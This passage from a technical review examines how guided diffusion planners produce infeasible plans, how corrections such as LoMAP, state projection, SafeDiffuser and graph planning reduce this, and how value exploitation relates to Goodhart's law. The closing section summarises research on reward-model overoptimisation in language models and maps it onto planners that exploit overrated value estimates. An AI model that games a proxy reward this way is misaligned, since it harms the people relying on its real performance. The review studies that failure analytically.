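On Maze2D, Liang and colleagues raised the average score from Diffuser's 119.5 to 144.3. In locomotion, they raised it from 77.5 to 83.4 without using the inverse model to revise plans, so that gain must come from selecting high-reward plans and training on them. The same steps may account for part of the Maze2D gain. They skipped the revision in locomotion because they reasoned that executing the generated actions gave states very close to the planned ones. Lee and Choi's later measurements of dynamics error suggest that this is truer of the hopper than of the walker.

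They also tested a pick-and-place task for which the model had no demonstrations. The average score rose 18%, from 31.7 to 37.5. The 27.9% gain in the paper's abstract is for one of the two versions of the task.

One of their examples is more directly about guidance. Without an extra reward, Diffuser planned a short route along the bottom of a maze. When they added a reward for passing through a point in the middle, the guided route reached that point but hit a wall. AdaptDiffuser's route reached the same point without a collision. This is a single case, but the start and goal were unchanged, so guidance is the likely cause of Diffuser's collision.

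### When several actions fit

An inverse model trained with squared error can output an action that doesn't produce the planned transition, even if that transition is possible. The best prediction under squared error is the average of the recorded actions for that pair of states, $\mathbb{E}[a|s,s']$, and the average of several actions that each produce the transition may not produce it.

The point mass doesn't have this problem, because only one action leads to each reachable state. If its velocity instead changed by $0.1a^2$, reaching a planned velocity of 0.05 from rest would require $a = 0.71$ or $a = -0.71$. If the recordings contain both equally often, the squared-error model predicts 0, and the mass doesn't move. Averaging two working actions is harmless when the actions between them also work, as when two motors push the same load and only their total force matters.

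An and Zhou say that several actions can lead to similar next states because of redundant motors, random dynamics and differences in the recorded behaviour. A diffusion inverse model avoids the averaging by generating an action from noise, given the current and planned states. In the example, it would return 0.71 about half the time and −0.71 otherwise. Diffusion Veteran, SAGE and *Ada-Diffuser* (2026) use such models. *Improving Diffusion Planners by Self-Supervised Action Gating with Energies* describes a small one, with 10 denoising steps and a reduced sampling temperature that makes the actions less random.

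An and Zhou also train their inverse model for classifier-free guidance by hiding the planned next state in some of the training examples. The same network then learns $p_I(a|s,g)$ when it receives the planned state and $p_B(a|s)$ when it doesn't. Dividing one by the other in the Bayes formula leaves a quantity proportional to $P(g|s,a)$. Exact guidance with scale $w$ therefore samples from

$$p_B(a|s)\,P(g|s,a)^w$$

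and a larger $w$ gives more weight to reaching the planned state and less to what the recorded behaviour usually did. Suppose one action reaches $g$ with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.3, but the recordings contain the less reliable action ten times as often. At $w = 1$ the model chooses the reliable action 23% of the time, and at $w = 3$ it does so 73% of the time.

This guidance doesn't help with an impossible state, for which $P(g|s,a)$ is zero for every action. A trained network still produces some ratio there, and a larger $w$ amplifies it even if it is meaningless. At best, the network has learned a likelihood that falls smoothly with the distance between the reached and planned states. Strong guidance would then pick the action that ends nearest to $g$, which is 0 for the jump.

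### Changing which action the model prefers

An and Zhou's main proposal, DPDP, concerns the choice among actions that can all carry out the planned transition. The recorded behaviour's preferences, $p_B$, settle that choice in an ordinary inverse model. DPDP replaces them with the preferences of a diffusion policy $p_Q$ trained to favour actions with high estimated value:

$$p^*(a|s,g) \propto P(g|s,a)\,p_Q(a|s) = p_I(a|s,g)\,\frac{p_Q(a|s)}{p_B(a|s)}$$

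The likelihood term stays the same, so the chosen action should still lead to the planned state. One version of DPDP combines the trained models' noise predictions during sampling and adds a correction step at each noise level, because the combined prediction isn't the exact score of the target distribution. The other version fine-tunes the inverse model to sample from approximately the same distribution by itself.

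| Tasks | Base planner | Value-trained policy alone | DPDP, combined while sampling | DPDP, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion | 83.4 | 88.8 | 84.5 | 84.3 |
| AntMaze | 81.2 | 81.4 | 82.4 | 85.7 |
| Maze2D | 159.5 | 158.2 | 168.9 | 167.4 |

The base planner is a version of Diffusion Veteran, which already has a diffusion inverse model, so the table measures the effect of the new preferences and doesn't compare diffusion with squared-error inverse models. It also doesn't test stronger guidance toward the planned state, because the base planner runs the conditional model without that guidance. Both versions of DPDP improved every average, although one dataset accounts for nearly three-quarters of the fine-tuned version's gain in AntMaze. In locomotion, the value-trained policy did better without a plan.

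A simpler way to use value at this point is to sample several actions from the inverse model and execute the one with the highest learned value. An and Zhou found that this helped in locomotion but gave only modest gains in Maze2D, where both versions of DPDP beat it on every maze. They warn that searching over more candidates can amplify overestimated values, as it does when ranking whole plans.

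None of these changes makes an impossible transition possible. If $g$ is unreachable, the true likelihood is zero for every action, whatever the preferences. In a trained model, the value-trained policy might then dominate the choice and produce a sensible action, but the agent would no longer be following the plan.

### Aiming several steps ahead

An inverse model can also aim for a planned state several steps away. The point mass cannot reach $(0.5, 0)$ in one step, but it can in 15, so that state is a reasonable target for an inverse model with a 15-step horizon. The mass would arrive 14 steps later than planned, which matters little in a maze but a great deal in a task such as catching a ball.

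A longer horizon also makes the action less sensitive to small errors in the plan. To reach a velocity $v_h$ after $h$ steps of constant acceleration, the mass needs $a = (v_h - v)/(0.1h)$. An error of 0.05 in the planned velocity changes the inferred action by 0.5 at $h = 1$ and by 0.05 at $h = 10$. But more action sequences lead to a distant state, so a model trained with squared error averages over more of them.

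*Generative Trajectory Stitching through Diffusion Composition* describes CompDiffuser, a planner that builds long plans from overlapping pieces, and tests several inverse-model horizons on a four-legged robot in the giant AntMaze. The test measures success rate, so it cannot show whether a horizon works well because it tolerates errors in the plan or because it gives the robot time to reach states it could not reach in one step.

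A separate experiment varied how much of the robot's state the plan specifies, while always giving the inverse model the robot's full current state. The table gives the success rates.

| AntMaze size | Position in the maze (2 numbers) | With joint positions (15 numbers) | With joint positions and velocities (29 numbers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 96% | 95% | 97% |
| Large | 86% | 66% | 66% |
| Giant | 65% | 41% | 28% |

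In the larger mazes, the planner did better when it planned only the robot's position and the inverse-dynamics model chose the leg movements. The paper suggests that this is because joint movements are hard to model over hundreds of steps. A position-only plan also has fewer ways to violate the dynamics, because any leg movement that takes the robot to the planned position is acceptable. The plan can still be infeasible, for example if it passes through a wall.

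### Planning again after each action

Decision Diffuser replans after every action, so each plan starts from the state the system actually reached. Bouvier and colleagues say that diffusion planners usually regenerate the plan every few steps when used on robots whose motors cannot directly control every part of their motion, a practice they consider wasteful. Decision Diffuser took 1.26 seconds on average to choose each hopper action. Starting from the previous plan and running 40 denoising steps cut this to 0.48 seconds without lowering the score. Running only 5 steps cut it to 0.06 seconds and lowered the score by less than 20%.

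Replanning corrects execution errors before they build up. CompDiffuser makes a new plan when the robot strays too far from the planned states. This raised its success rate from 27% to 65% in the giant AntMaze, and from 53% to 68% in the giant maze for a simple moving point. Replanning made less difference in the medium and large mazes.

Replanning doesn't correct a fault that the planner keeps repeating. If the point mass receives the jump as its next planned state and the inverse model returns 0, the mass stays at rest, and the next plan starts from the same place. Fresh random noise may produce a better plan. If 5% of plans from that state contain the jump, ten faulty plans in a row are almost impossible. If 90% do, the chance is 35%. Replanning therefore works well against occasional random faults, but poorly when the model usually plans through a wall for a given start and goal, or when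 the value function gives the same bad plan the highest score every time.

A correction can also come too late. A point mass moving at a speed of 1 travels another 0.55 before it can stop. If its plans go through a wall until the mass is 0.4 away, and only then go around, the mass hits the wall even though the last plan was right.

Random dynamics create a further difficulty, because a planned transition may then be possible but depend on luck. Ajay and colleagues repeated the cube-pushing task under torque control while replacing some of the planner's actions with random ones:

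| Share of actions replaced | Decision Diffuser | Diffuser |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.7% | 72.4% |
| 5% | 77.3% | 63.2% |
| 10% | 53.2% | 52.3% |
| 15% | 41.3% | 41.6% |

Random actions make the task harder for any method, so some of the decline is unavoidable. But Decision Diffuser also lost its whole advantage over Diffuser. Ajay and colleagues attribute the decline to conditioning on return, which cannot distinguish a high return earned by good actions from one that came from a lucky disturbance. A planner conditioned on a high return may then plan a lucky transition. The inverse model returns the action recorded with that transition, although the action usually leads somewhere else. The planner then replans from the state actually reached and may plan another lucky transition.

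## Can guided sampling be held to feasible plans?

Guided sampling can only partly be held to feasible plans. An inverse-dynamics model cannot change a plan's states, but a planner can correct them after each denoising step, while the rest of the plan can still adapt. The effect of a correction depends on the information it uses. LoMAP uses only recorded data, DDAT uses a simulator, and *SafeDiffuser* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses constraints written by a person, such as the outline of an obstacle. Each method reduces the faults it targets, but a strong correction can make a plan impossible to follow, and a plan that obeys the dynamics can still have a wrong predicted value.

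### Projecting onto nearby recordings

Lee and Choi insert LoMAP (Local Manifold Approximation and Projection) into Diffuser's loop, right after the guided draw of $\tau^{i-1}$. The correction needs no training. For each draw, the planner does the following:

1. Estimate the clean plan from $\tau^{i-1}$ with the denoising network.
2. Find the $k$ recorded trajectories most similar to this estimate, with $k$ set to 5, 10 or 20.
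3. Add fresh noise of level $i-1$ to each of these neighbours.
4. Run principal component analysis on the noisy neighbours, which finds the directions in which they vary most, and keep enough directions to cover 99% of the variance.
5. Project the plan onto the subspace that these directions span.

The planner then overwrites the first state with the real one, as Diffuser does. Searching every recording at every step would be slow, so Lee and Choi cluster the recordings beforehand and search only the closest clusters.

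The projection, as printed, is

$$\tau^{i-1} \leftarrow U U^\top \tau^{i-1}$$

where the columns of $U$ are the directions kept in step 4. This formula has a problem if the analysis subtracts the neighbours' average first, as principal component analysis usually does. Suppose the neighbours are the points (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, 1). They vary only horizontally, so $U$ is the horizontal direction, and the formula moves the recorded point (1, 1) to (1, 0), away from all the data. The centred version subtracts the average $m$ and adds it back, giving $m + UU^\top(\tau - m)$, and leaves the point where it is. The paper's appendix on implementation covers the neighbour search and the choice of denoising steps but doesn't mention centring. Given the gains that Lee and Choi report, their code probably handles the average consistently, but anyone working from the printed formula should add the centring.

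The projection also removes most of the plan's noise. In their large maze, a plan has 256 steps of 6 numbers, or 1,536 entries, so noise with standard deviation 1 in every entry has a length of about 39. Twenty neighbours span at most 20 directions, and the noise within those directions has a length of about 4.5. The next denoising step therefore starts from a plan with far less noise than the network saw in training at that level. This matters most early in sampling, when a plan is mostly noise, which may be one reason Lee and Choi got better results by projecting only in the middle and late steps. They suggest two other reasons, that early estimates of the clean plan lean toward common behaviour and that the learned denoising steps are least accurate in the middle of sampling.

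A local subspace can also include plans that go through obstacles. If some neighbours pass an obstacle on the left and others on the right, the subspace includes the routes halfway between them, so projection leaves a plan through the obstacle unchanged. The method depends on finding neighbours that all take the same corridor.

### How many crossings remain

A start-goal pair fails the wall-crossing test described earlier if any of its sampled plans crosses a wall. Lee and Choi used this test to compare LoMAP with Diffuser and with three corrections adapted from other work. The first approximates the walls with spheres and adds a gradient that pushes plans out of them. The second adds extra random sampling steps at each noise level. The third uses a separately trained policy to choose subgoals, then fixes them along the plan. The table shows the share of failed pairs in the large maze.

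| Plans per pair | Diffuser | Wall gradient | Extra sampling steps | Fixed subgoals | LoMAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| 20 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| 30 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.38 |

LoMAP did best at every sample size, but more than a third of the pairs still fail. As with Diffuser, the crossings are concentrated in certain pairs. If they were spread evenly, a failure rate of 0.35 with ten plans would rise to 0.73 with thirty, but the observed rate barely increases. LoMAP seems to have removed many of the occasional crossings but few of the persistent ones.

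The wall gradient did little better than Diffuser, although it was the only correction that used the position of the walls. Lee and Choi suggest that gradients work poorly for regions of this shape. A gradient moves a point out through the nearest side of a wall, which may be the wrong side.

This test uses no value guidance, but the locomotion results do involve a value gradient. There, LoMAP lowered the squared dynamics error on all nine datasets, by between 8% and 39%. The size of the reduction has little to do with the gain in return:

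| Dataset | Dynamics error, Diffuser | Dynamics error, LoMAP | Score, Diffuser | Score, LoMAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 0.024 | 0.021 | 74.3 | 93.7 |
| Walker, medium | 0.395 | 0.293 | 79.6 | 79.9 |
| Half-cheetah, medium-replay | 0.710 | 0.555 | 37.7 | 39.1 |
| Walker, medium-replay | 0.829 | 0.506 | 70.6 | 78.7 |

About 40% of LoMAP's total gain in locomotion comes from the medium hopper dataset, although the dynamics error there was already tiny and fell by only an eighth. LoMAP may help on that dataset by keeping plans close to good recorded behaviour rather than by making them more feasible. Tuning may also contribute. Lee and Choi chose LoMAP's guidance scale from six values and $k$ from three, but took Diffuser's scores from its original paper, which used a guidance scale of 0.1 on all but one of these datasets.

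LoMAP's largest gains came on AntMaze, where Lee and Choi added it to Hierarchical Diffuser. This planner uses one diffusion model to generate a chain of subgoals 15 steps apart and another to fill in the movements between them. Without correction, many subgoal chains ran through walls, and the lower-level model had to connect points that no feasible path joins in the time allowed. Projecting the subgoal chains with LoMAP raised the average score from 55.3 to 86.7, with gains of 19 to 51 points per dataset. Plain Diffuser with LoMAP scored only 34.2, so the division into subgoals matters at least as much as the projection.

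### Keeping several routes open

In the plot where restoration gap guidance produced plans bunched around a few paths, LoMAP's plans were spread over several routes. Lee and Choi report no measure of diversity, so the only evidence is this plot of a single start and goal.

The difference is plausible because LoMAP, unlike a penalty on untypical plans, compares each plan only with its nearest recordings. A plan on a rare route is therefore compared with recordings of that route, if the dataset contains enough of them. Lee and Choi combined LoMAP with the low-density guide mentioned earlier. In their plots, LoMAP removed the guide's routes through walls but kept its new shortcuts.

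### Projecting onto reachable states

Where a simulator is available, the planner can enforce the dynamics directly. Bouvier and colleagues assume a simulator that returns the next state for any state and action, without access to its equations. Their basic projection walks through the plan from the first state:

1. From the current state, simulate every extreme action, meaning every combination of the motors' minimum and maximum commands.
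2. Take all weighted averages of the resulting states as an approximation of the reachable set.
3. Replace the planned next state with the closest point in this approximation.
4. Move to that point and repeat.

A hopper with 3 motors needs 8 simulations per step. A four-legged robot with 12 motors needs 4,096.

The approximation is exact if the next state changes linearly with the action, as it does for the point mass in the previous section. It can fail where contact is involved. Suppose a crate moves only if the push exceeds half the maximum, and then at a speed between 0.05 and 0.1. Full pushes in opposite directions give velocities of −0.1 and 0.1, and their weighted averages include 0.02, which no push can produce. Bouvier and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and report that it had only a small effect in their experiments.

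Projection can also make a plan feasible but useless. If the point mass's plan jumps to position 0.5 and stays there at rest, the reachable state closest to the plan at every step is the current one. The projected plan therefore obeys the dynamics, but the point mass never moves.

Bouvier and colleagues describe a second projection meant to keep the result closer to the plan. It penalises distance to a reference trajectory as well as distance to the plan. In training the reference is a recorded trajectory, but when generating plans they use the unprojected plan. Both distances are then measured to the same point, so the closest state is the same as with the first projection. The version with a reference did keep the hopper upright longer, but it also applied the projections on a different schedule, which may explain the difference.

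Two projections that take less computation use the planned actions. One replaces each planned next state with the state the planned action produces in the simulator. The other does the same after correcting the action with a small network, which takes the difference between the planned and simulated states as input. Both give feasible plans by construction, as long as the actions stay within their limits. The table shows survival rates when the robot executes a whole plan of 200 or 300 steps without replanning.

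| Robot | No projection | Simulate the planned action | Simulate the corrected action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 50% | 13% | 72% |
| Walker | 58% | 82% | 86% |
| Half-cheetah | 87% | 97% | 100% |
| Quadcopter | 65% | 76% | 87% |

Both projections have a statewise admissibility error of zero, but with one of them the hopper survived much less often than with no projection. That projection simulates the planned actions and discards the planned states, so nothing corrects the trajectory when small errors in the actions accumulate, and a feasible plan can still end in a fall.

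### When to project

Projecting too early does harm. A planned state at high noise is close to random, and the nearest reachable state to a random point tells the sampler little. Bouvier and colleagues compared three schedules:

| Schedule | Hopper survival | Hopper reward | Quadcopter reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| At every denoising step | 27% | 131 | 16 |
| Gradually, at low noise | 65% | 364 | 93 |
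| Only at the end | 63% | 345 | 93 |

In a slalom between two obstacles, none of the quadcopter plans from the first schedule got through, compared with 81% and 79% for the other two. Dynamics errors were small under every schedule, so checking feasibility alone would not have revealed this failure.

The gradual schedule and the final projection are nearly the same procedure here because Bouvier and colleagues use only five denoising steps. Their formulas give a noise level of about 0.17 at the fourth step, where the gradual schedule projects roughly 15% of the transitions. At the fifth step, both schedules project all of them. The similar results therefore don't show whether projecting during sampling is better than projecting a finished plan.

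A real four-legged robot reached a goal line three metres away in 23 of 30 trials with action-corrected plans and in 10 of 30 with plans from the uncorrected model. Each model's 30 trials consisted of only three plans run ten times each, so they are not 30 independent tests. In simulation, the same robot survived every run with and without projection.

Bouvier and colleagues also built the projection into the training loss, expecting the network to learn to anticipate it. This increased the loss and did not improve the plans. Projection also slows sampling. Generating eight 300-step hopper plans took 0.1 seconds without projection, between 7 and 28 seconds with the two state projections, and about a second with the corrected actions. The method also assumes a perfect simulator, and a learned replacement would introduce its own errors. Because these models use no value function, the experiments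 don't show how well the projection would keep plans feasible under strong guidance.

### Constraints written by hand

Xiao and colleagues constrain each planned state with a function $b$ that is positive where the state is safe and negative where it isn't. For a robot under a roof, $b$ is the height of the roof minus the height of the robot's head. Their method uses a control barrier function, a tool from control theory that limits how fast a system may approach the edge of the safe region. They apply this limit to how the plan changes during denoising, rather than to the robot's motion as control engineers do.

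At each denoising step the model proposes a change to every planned state. SafeDiffuser replaces it with the closest change $\nu$ that satisfies

$$\nabla b \cdot \nu + \varepsilon\,(b - \gamma) \ge 0$$

where $\varepsilon$ sets how quickly the state must become safe and $\gamma$ is a small safety margin. The first term is the rate at which $b$ changes, so the condition requires the shortfall $\gamma - b$ to shrink at least as fast as $e^{-\varepsilon t}$, with $t$ counting denoising steps. After $N$ steps,

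$$b \ge \gamma - (\gamma - b_{\text{start}})\,e^{-\varepsilon N}$$

With $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.01$, a state that starts at $b = -1$ becomes safe after about 4.6 steps. This agrees with the experiments, which needed at least three corrected steps; the researchers used ten as a precaution. In the large maze, they added two obstacles that the recorded trajectories do not avoid. The worst planned state over 100 runs had $b = 0.010$, the margin they had asked for, compared with −0.983 for Diffuser.

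This guarantee covers only the positions of the planned states. The condition includes the dynamics of denoising but not those of the robot, so the robot may be unable to move from one safe state to the next. Two successive safe states can also lie on opposite sides of an obstacle that blocks the path between them. Xiao and colleagues leave the motion between states to a lower-level controller.

The SafeDiffuser paper also describes a fault that the method itself causes, the local trap. If a state reaches the obstacle's edge early in sampling, the constraint never lets it cross, even if the rest of the plan ends up on the other side. The finished plan then contains a state on the boundary and a jump to the next state. In the paper's maze test, the basic version of SafeDiffuser produced at least one trapped state in every run. Two variants relax the constraint early in sampling, one by penalizing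 violations instead of forbidding them and the other by growing the obstacle from almost nothing to full size. They still left a trap in 36% to 48% of runs.

These jumps had little effect on the scores. In the maze, SafeDiffuser's variants scored between 1.52 and 1.59, compared with 1.60 for Diffuser. An older method that also satisfied the constraints scored about zero because its plans did not work at all. But the ball earns this score by reaching the goal, and the obstacles appear to exist only in the constraint, so Diffuser's score does not fall when the ball rolls through them. In locomotion, the corrected plans scored 0.31 on the walker and 0.43 on the hopper, compared with 0.35 and 0.46 for Diffuser. Simplifying the equations to include only the two most violated constraints removed almost all of the extra computing time.

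SafeDiffuser also needs constraints written as differentiable functions. Such a function is easy to write for a roof and possible for a maze wall, but no one has one for the full dynamics of a walking robot.

### When the correction makes the plan impossible

A planner that pushes one planned state out of an obstacle leaves its neighbours where they were, and only the denoising network can smooth out the kink. Yang and colleagues call the failure of this smoothing manifold rupture, and prove a condition under which it happens. Let $d$ be the plan's distance from the data manifold, $f_\perp$ the part of the safety push that points away from the manifold, and $C$ the greatest length that the learned score can have nearby. If

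$$d\,\big(\|f_\perp\| - C\big) > \tfrac{1}{2}R$$

then the expected squared distance from the manifold grows at the next step, provided the step is small. The number $R$ limits the effect of the random noise. The idea is that the score can pull back no harder than $C$, so a stronger push wins. The condition is stricter than necessary, because it treats the noise as if it pulled the plan back as hard as possible. Around a flat manifold, the noise only increases the expected squared distance, and weaker pushes suffice.

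The same theorem applies to a value gradient, because the theorem doesn't depend on the source of the push. It is consistent with the earlier result that an exact score would eventually overcome any bounded push as the noise vanished, because it relies on a trained network's output being bounded.

Yang and colleagues could not easily measure $f_\perp$ or $R$, so they compared the whole safety push with the whole score in SafeDiffuser-style sampling. Over 100 maze episodes, the push was larger than the score at least once in every episode, and its median size was 78.7 times that of the score where a constraint was active. These results make rupture likely but don't show it directly, because part of the push may run along the manifold.

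Their navigation test gives more direct evidence. In each of 100 episodes per planner, a ball had to travel between random points in the large maze without touching a wall or entering a circular unsafe region.

| Planner | Reached the goal safely | Hit a wall | Entered the unsafe region | Smallest planned margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuser | 52% | 26% | 21% | −0.924 |
| Clipping states to the safe region | 37% | 30% | 33% | about 0 |
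| SafeDiffuser | 36% | 40% | 23% | 0.010 |
| Graph-Guided Safe Diffuser | 98% | 2% | 0% | 0.770 |

SafeDiffuser kept every planned state outside the unsafe region, but the ball still entered that region in 23% of episodes, slightly more often than with uncorrected plans. Wall collisions rose from 26% to 40%. That increase is about twice its standard error, so it is probably real but imprecisely measured. Clipping also satisfied the constraint in the plan but lowered the success rate.

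The comparison puts SafeDiffuser at a disadvantage. Yang and colleagues reran all the baselines themselves and used SafeDiffuser's basic version, which had a trap in every plan in the original tests. The relaxed versions might have done better. SafeDiffuser's maze scores hardly fell in the original tests, but unlike this test, those didn't count contact with a wall as a failure.

### Planning around obstacles on a graph

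Graph-Guided Safe Diffuser keeps the safety correction out of denoising altogether. Before planning, a network sorts the recorded states into clusters, about 60 of them in the best maze setting, and each cluster becomes a node with a representative state. Two nodes get an edge if some recording moves from one to the other in 32 steps. The planner then works as follows:

1. Delete every node whose representative state is unsafe.
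2. Find the cheapest path from start to goal through the remaining nodes, where short and frequently recorded edges cost less.
3. For each edge on the path, generate a 32-step segment with an ordinary diffusion model, fixing its first and last states by inpainting.
4. Join the segments.

Using distance alone in step 2, the planner succeeded in only 80% of episodes, because it chose convenient edges that few recordings support. Adding the frequency term raised success to between 95% and 98% in every setting tried. The diffusion segments also improved results. On the walker, they scored 0.496, while joining the nodes with straight lines or smooth curves scored at most 0.024, even though the curves stayed farther from the roof.

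In locomotion, the graph planner scored 0.497 on the walker and 0.528 on the hopper, compared with 0.349 and 0.444 for Diffuser. Some of its advantage in the maze may come from plan length rather than safety. Its plans average 220 steps and adapt to the distance, while Diffuser always plans 384 steps, even for short trips. Yang and colleagues also chose the clustering setting based on success rates, which ranged from 85% to 98%.

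They prove that the probability of a segment straying beyond the safety margin is at most $2M e^{-cM}$ for a plan of $M$ segments, where $c$ grows with the margin and shrinks with the randomness of the segments and the length of the plan. They conclude that dividing a plan into more, shorter segments makes it safer, but this upper bound rises with $M$ until $M$ exceeds $1/c$. With $c = 0.1$, the bound is 1.8 for one segment and 7.4 for ten. It is informative only when it is below 1, which takes more than about 45 segments.

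### New routes and wrong values

Staying close to the recordings rules out some good plans. Diffuser, for example, built V-shaped paths from straight recordings. If the recorded paths all have constant speed, any weighted average of them is also straight with constant speed, so a LoMAP subspace fitted to them contains no bend. At low noise, the projection would flatten the V. Lee and Choi acknowledge that LoMAP may restrict new behaviour, and suggest adding synthetic trajectories that join recorded ones.

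The graph planner could build the V-shaped path, because two straight recorded trajectories that cross can share a node, where the path may switch from one to the other. It could not use a passage that no recorded trajectory goes through, and it returns a single route. The corrections in DDAT and SafeDiffuser are not limited to recorded passages, although the underlying diffusion model still favours plans similar to its training data.

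How much a correction helps against value exploitation depends on the value function's errors. In the three-route maze from earlier, where wall crossings are rare but overrated, the best average return that guidance can reach is 0.62. If a correction removes nine out of ten crossings, the best return rises to 0.84, at $\omega = 4.6$. But at $\omega = 6$, about 29% of plans still cross walls, because guidance multiplies the crossings that remain.

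If the crossing is replaced with the earlier feasible drive into a dead end, which is equally rare and equally overrated, DDAT has nothing to correct. SafeDiffuser would act only if someone had specified the dead end as a constraint. LoMAP and the graph would keep the plan if similar drives occur in the recordings. The best return stays at 0.62.

Correcting a plan can also leave its predicted value out of date. If the projection turns a plan that crosses a wall into one that stops at the wall, the high prediction applies only to the original plan, but choosing among corrected plans by their old scores would still favour this one. Recomputing the reward along the corrected states, as AdaptDiffuser does for its training plans, avoids this if a simulator and the reward function are available. The value function then matters only for rewards after the plan ends.

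## Is this an instance of Goodhart's law?

Value exploitation is an instance of Goodhart's law, but some other failures of guided planners are not. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone relies on it to control a system. The law is better known as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In a guided planner, the measure is the predicted return and the goal is the real return. Raising the guidance scale $\omega$ pushes plans harder toward high predicted return.

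### Four variants

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which optimising a measure can break its link to a goal. The last column applies them to planning.

| Variant | How the link breaks | In guided planning |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting for a high measure also selects for noise in it | Plans that the value network happens to overrate |
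| Extremal | Selection reaches states where the old relationship no longer holds | Plans unlike the recordings, including wall crossings |
| Causal | An intervention changes the measure without the usual effect on the goal | Planned states that move without actions that reach them |
| Adversarial | Another agent with different goals exploits the measure | No counterpart |

Regressional Goodhart always occurs when the value network is noisy, but it can't explain why real return falls under strong guidance. If real returns and errors are independent and Gaussian, the expected real gain is a fixed fraction of the predicted gain (80% with the variances used earlier), so real return keeps rising with predicted return. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the easiest variant to beat, because Bayes' rule can correct for it. Here the correction multiplies every prediction by 0.8, which for a planner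 is the same as lowering $\omega$ by a fifth. This makes the predictions more accurate but doesn't make any guidance scale safer.

Extremal Goodhart can produce the fall in real return. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two forms of it. In model insufficiency, a simplified relationship fits the observed region but fails outside it. In a change of regime, the relationship itself differs beyond some boundary. Plans that cross walls fit the second form, because planned reward tracks real return throughout the recorded data but can stop doing so once a plan includes an impossible transition.

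The causal variant fits more loosely. One of Manheim and Garrabrant's examples is a teacher who changes students' grades, which raises the measure without any learning. In recorded behaviour, actions lead to states and states earn reward. Guidance can change the planned states directly, and if the denoising network doesn't adjust the actions to match, the predicted return rises although the robot will perform no better.

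Some failures aren't instances of Goodhart's law. An unguided planner optimises no measure, so its wall crossings and failed block stacks can't be Goodhart effects. The infeasible trajectories that Goli and colleagues warn about aren't either, because the guide there is correct and the errors come from approximate sampling. When return falls as $\omega$ grows, both such sampling errors and value exploitation may be contributing.

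### Over-optimisation in language models

The most detailed measurements of Goodhart's law in machine learning come from language models. Developers often train these models against a reward model, a network that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. Measuring the effects of too much of this training would take many human judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on most of those labels.

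They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score. One method was best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The other was reinforcement learning, which changes the language model's weights. They measured the amount of optimisation as the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimised distribution $q$ and the original one $p$:

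$$d = \sqrt{D_{KL}(q\,\|\,p)}, \qquad D_{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \mathbb{E}_q\big[\ln (q/p)\big]$$

The gold scores rose and then fell, and two formulas fitted them well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

The coefficients differ between the two methods. Under the best-of-$n$ formula, the score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Under the reinforcement-learning formula, it returns at about 2.7 times the peak distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula from data with up to 1,000 answers, then tested it with up to 60,000, so its fit beyond 1,000 was a prediction. The reinforcement-learning formula has an infinite slope at $d = 0$ and probably fails near that point.

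Larger proxies and more training data gave higher gold scores, but the gold scores of language models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at nearly the same KL divergence. This suggests that a better generator doesn't make a flawed measure much safer to optimise. Two sizes are weak evidence, but the maze calculations gave a similar result: making crossings a thousand times rarer in the diffusion model only doubled the guidance scale at which they became dominant.

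### The same curve in a planner

Each part of the language-model experiment has a counterpart in planning:

| Language model | Guided planner |
|---|---|
| Original model | Unguided diffusion model |
| Answer to a prompt | Plan from the current state |
| Proxy reward model | Value function |
| Gold reward model | Real return in a simulator |
| Best-of-$n$ sampling | Ranking finished plans |
| Reinforcement learning | Guidance |

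For Gaussian plans with covariance $\Sigma$ and a linear value function with gradient $g$, guidance shifts the mean by $\omega\Sigma g$ and leaves the covariance alone. The KL divergence between two such Gaussians is half the squared shift, measured relative to the covariance:

$$D_{KL} = \tfrac{1}{2}(\omega\Sigma g)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (\omega\Sigma g) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\omega^2\, g^\top\Sigma g$$

So $d$ is proportional to $\omega$. In the earlier example with speed and mismatch, $g^\top\Sigma g = 1.0025$ and $d \approx 0.71\,\omega$. The predicted return rises by $\omega\, g^\top\Sigma g$, which is also proportional to $d$. Similarly, the proxy scores in Gao and colleagues' experiments eventually seemed to grow roughly linearly in $d$, although a straight line fitted the whole range poorly.

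If the real return is linear as well, it follows a straight line and never turns. If it bends, the best-of-$n$ formula appears exactly. Suppose speed $x$ has mean 0 and variance 1 in the recordings, the network predicts a return of $x$, and the real return is $x - 0.1x^2$ because very fast gaits are unstable. Guidance raises the predicted return by $\omega$ and the real return by

$$\omega - 0.1\,\omega^2 = d\,(\sqrt{2} - 0.2\,d)$$

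The real gain peaks at 2.5 when $\omega = 5$ and disappears at $\omega = 10$, where the network predicts a gain of 10. This is model insufficiency. The squared term is small near the recorded speeds, so a linear fit looks good there. Gao and colleagues attribute $\beta$ mainly to extremal Goodhart, and this example shows that leaving out the squared term is enough to produce it, even without noise in the value function.

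Outside the Gaussian case, $d$ may not track $\omega$. In the maze with one corridor and a rare, overrated wall crossing, $d$ is 0.20 at $\omega = 3$ and rises to 1.66 at $\omega = 6.9$, where half the plans cross the wall. It cannot exceed 2.63, its value when every plan crosses.

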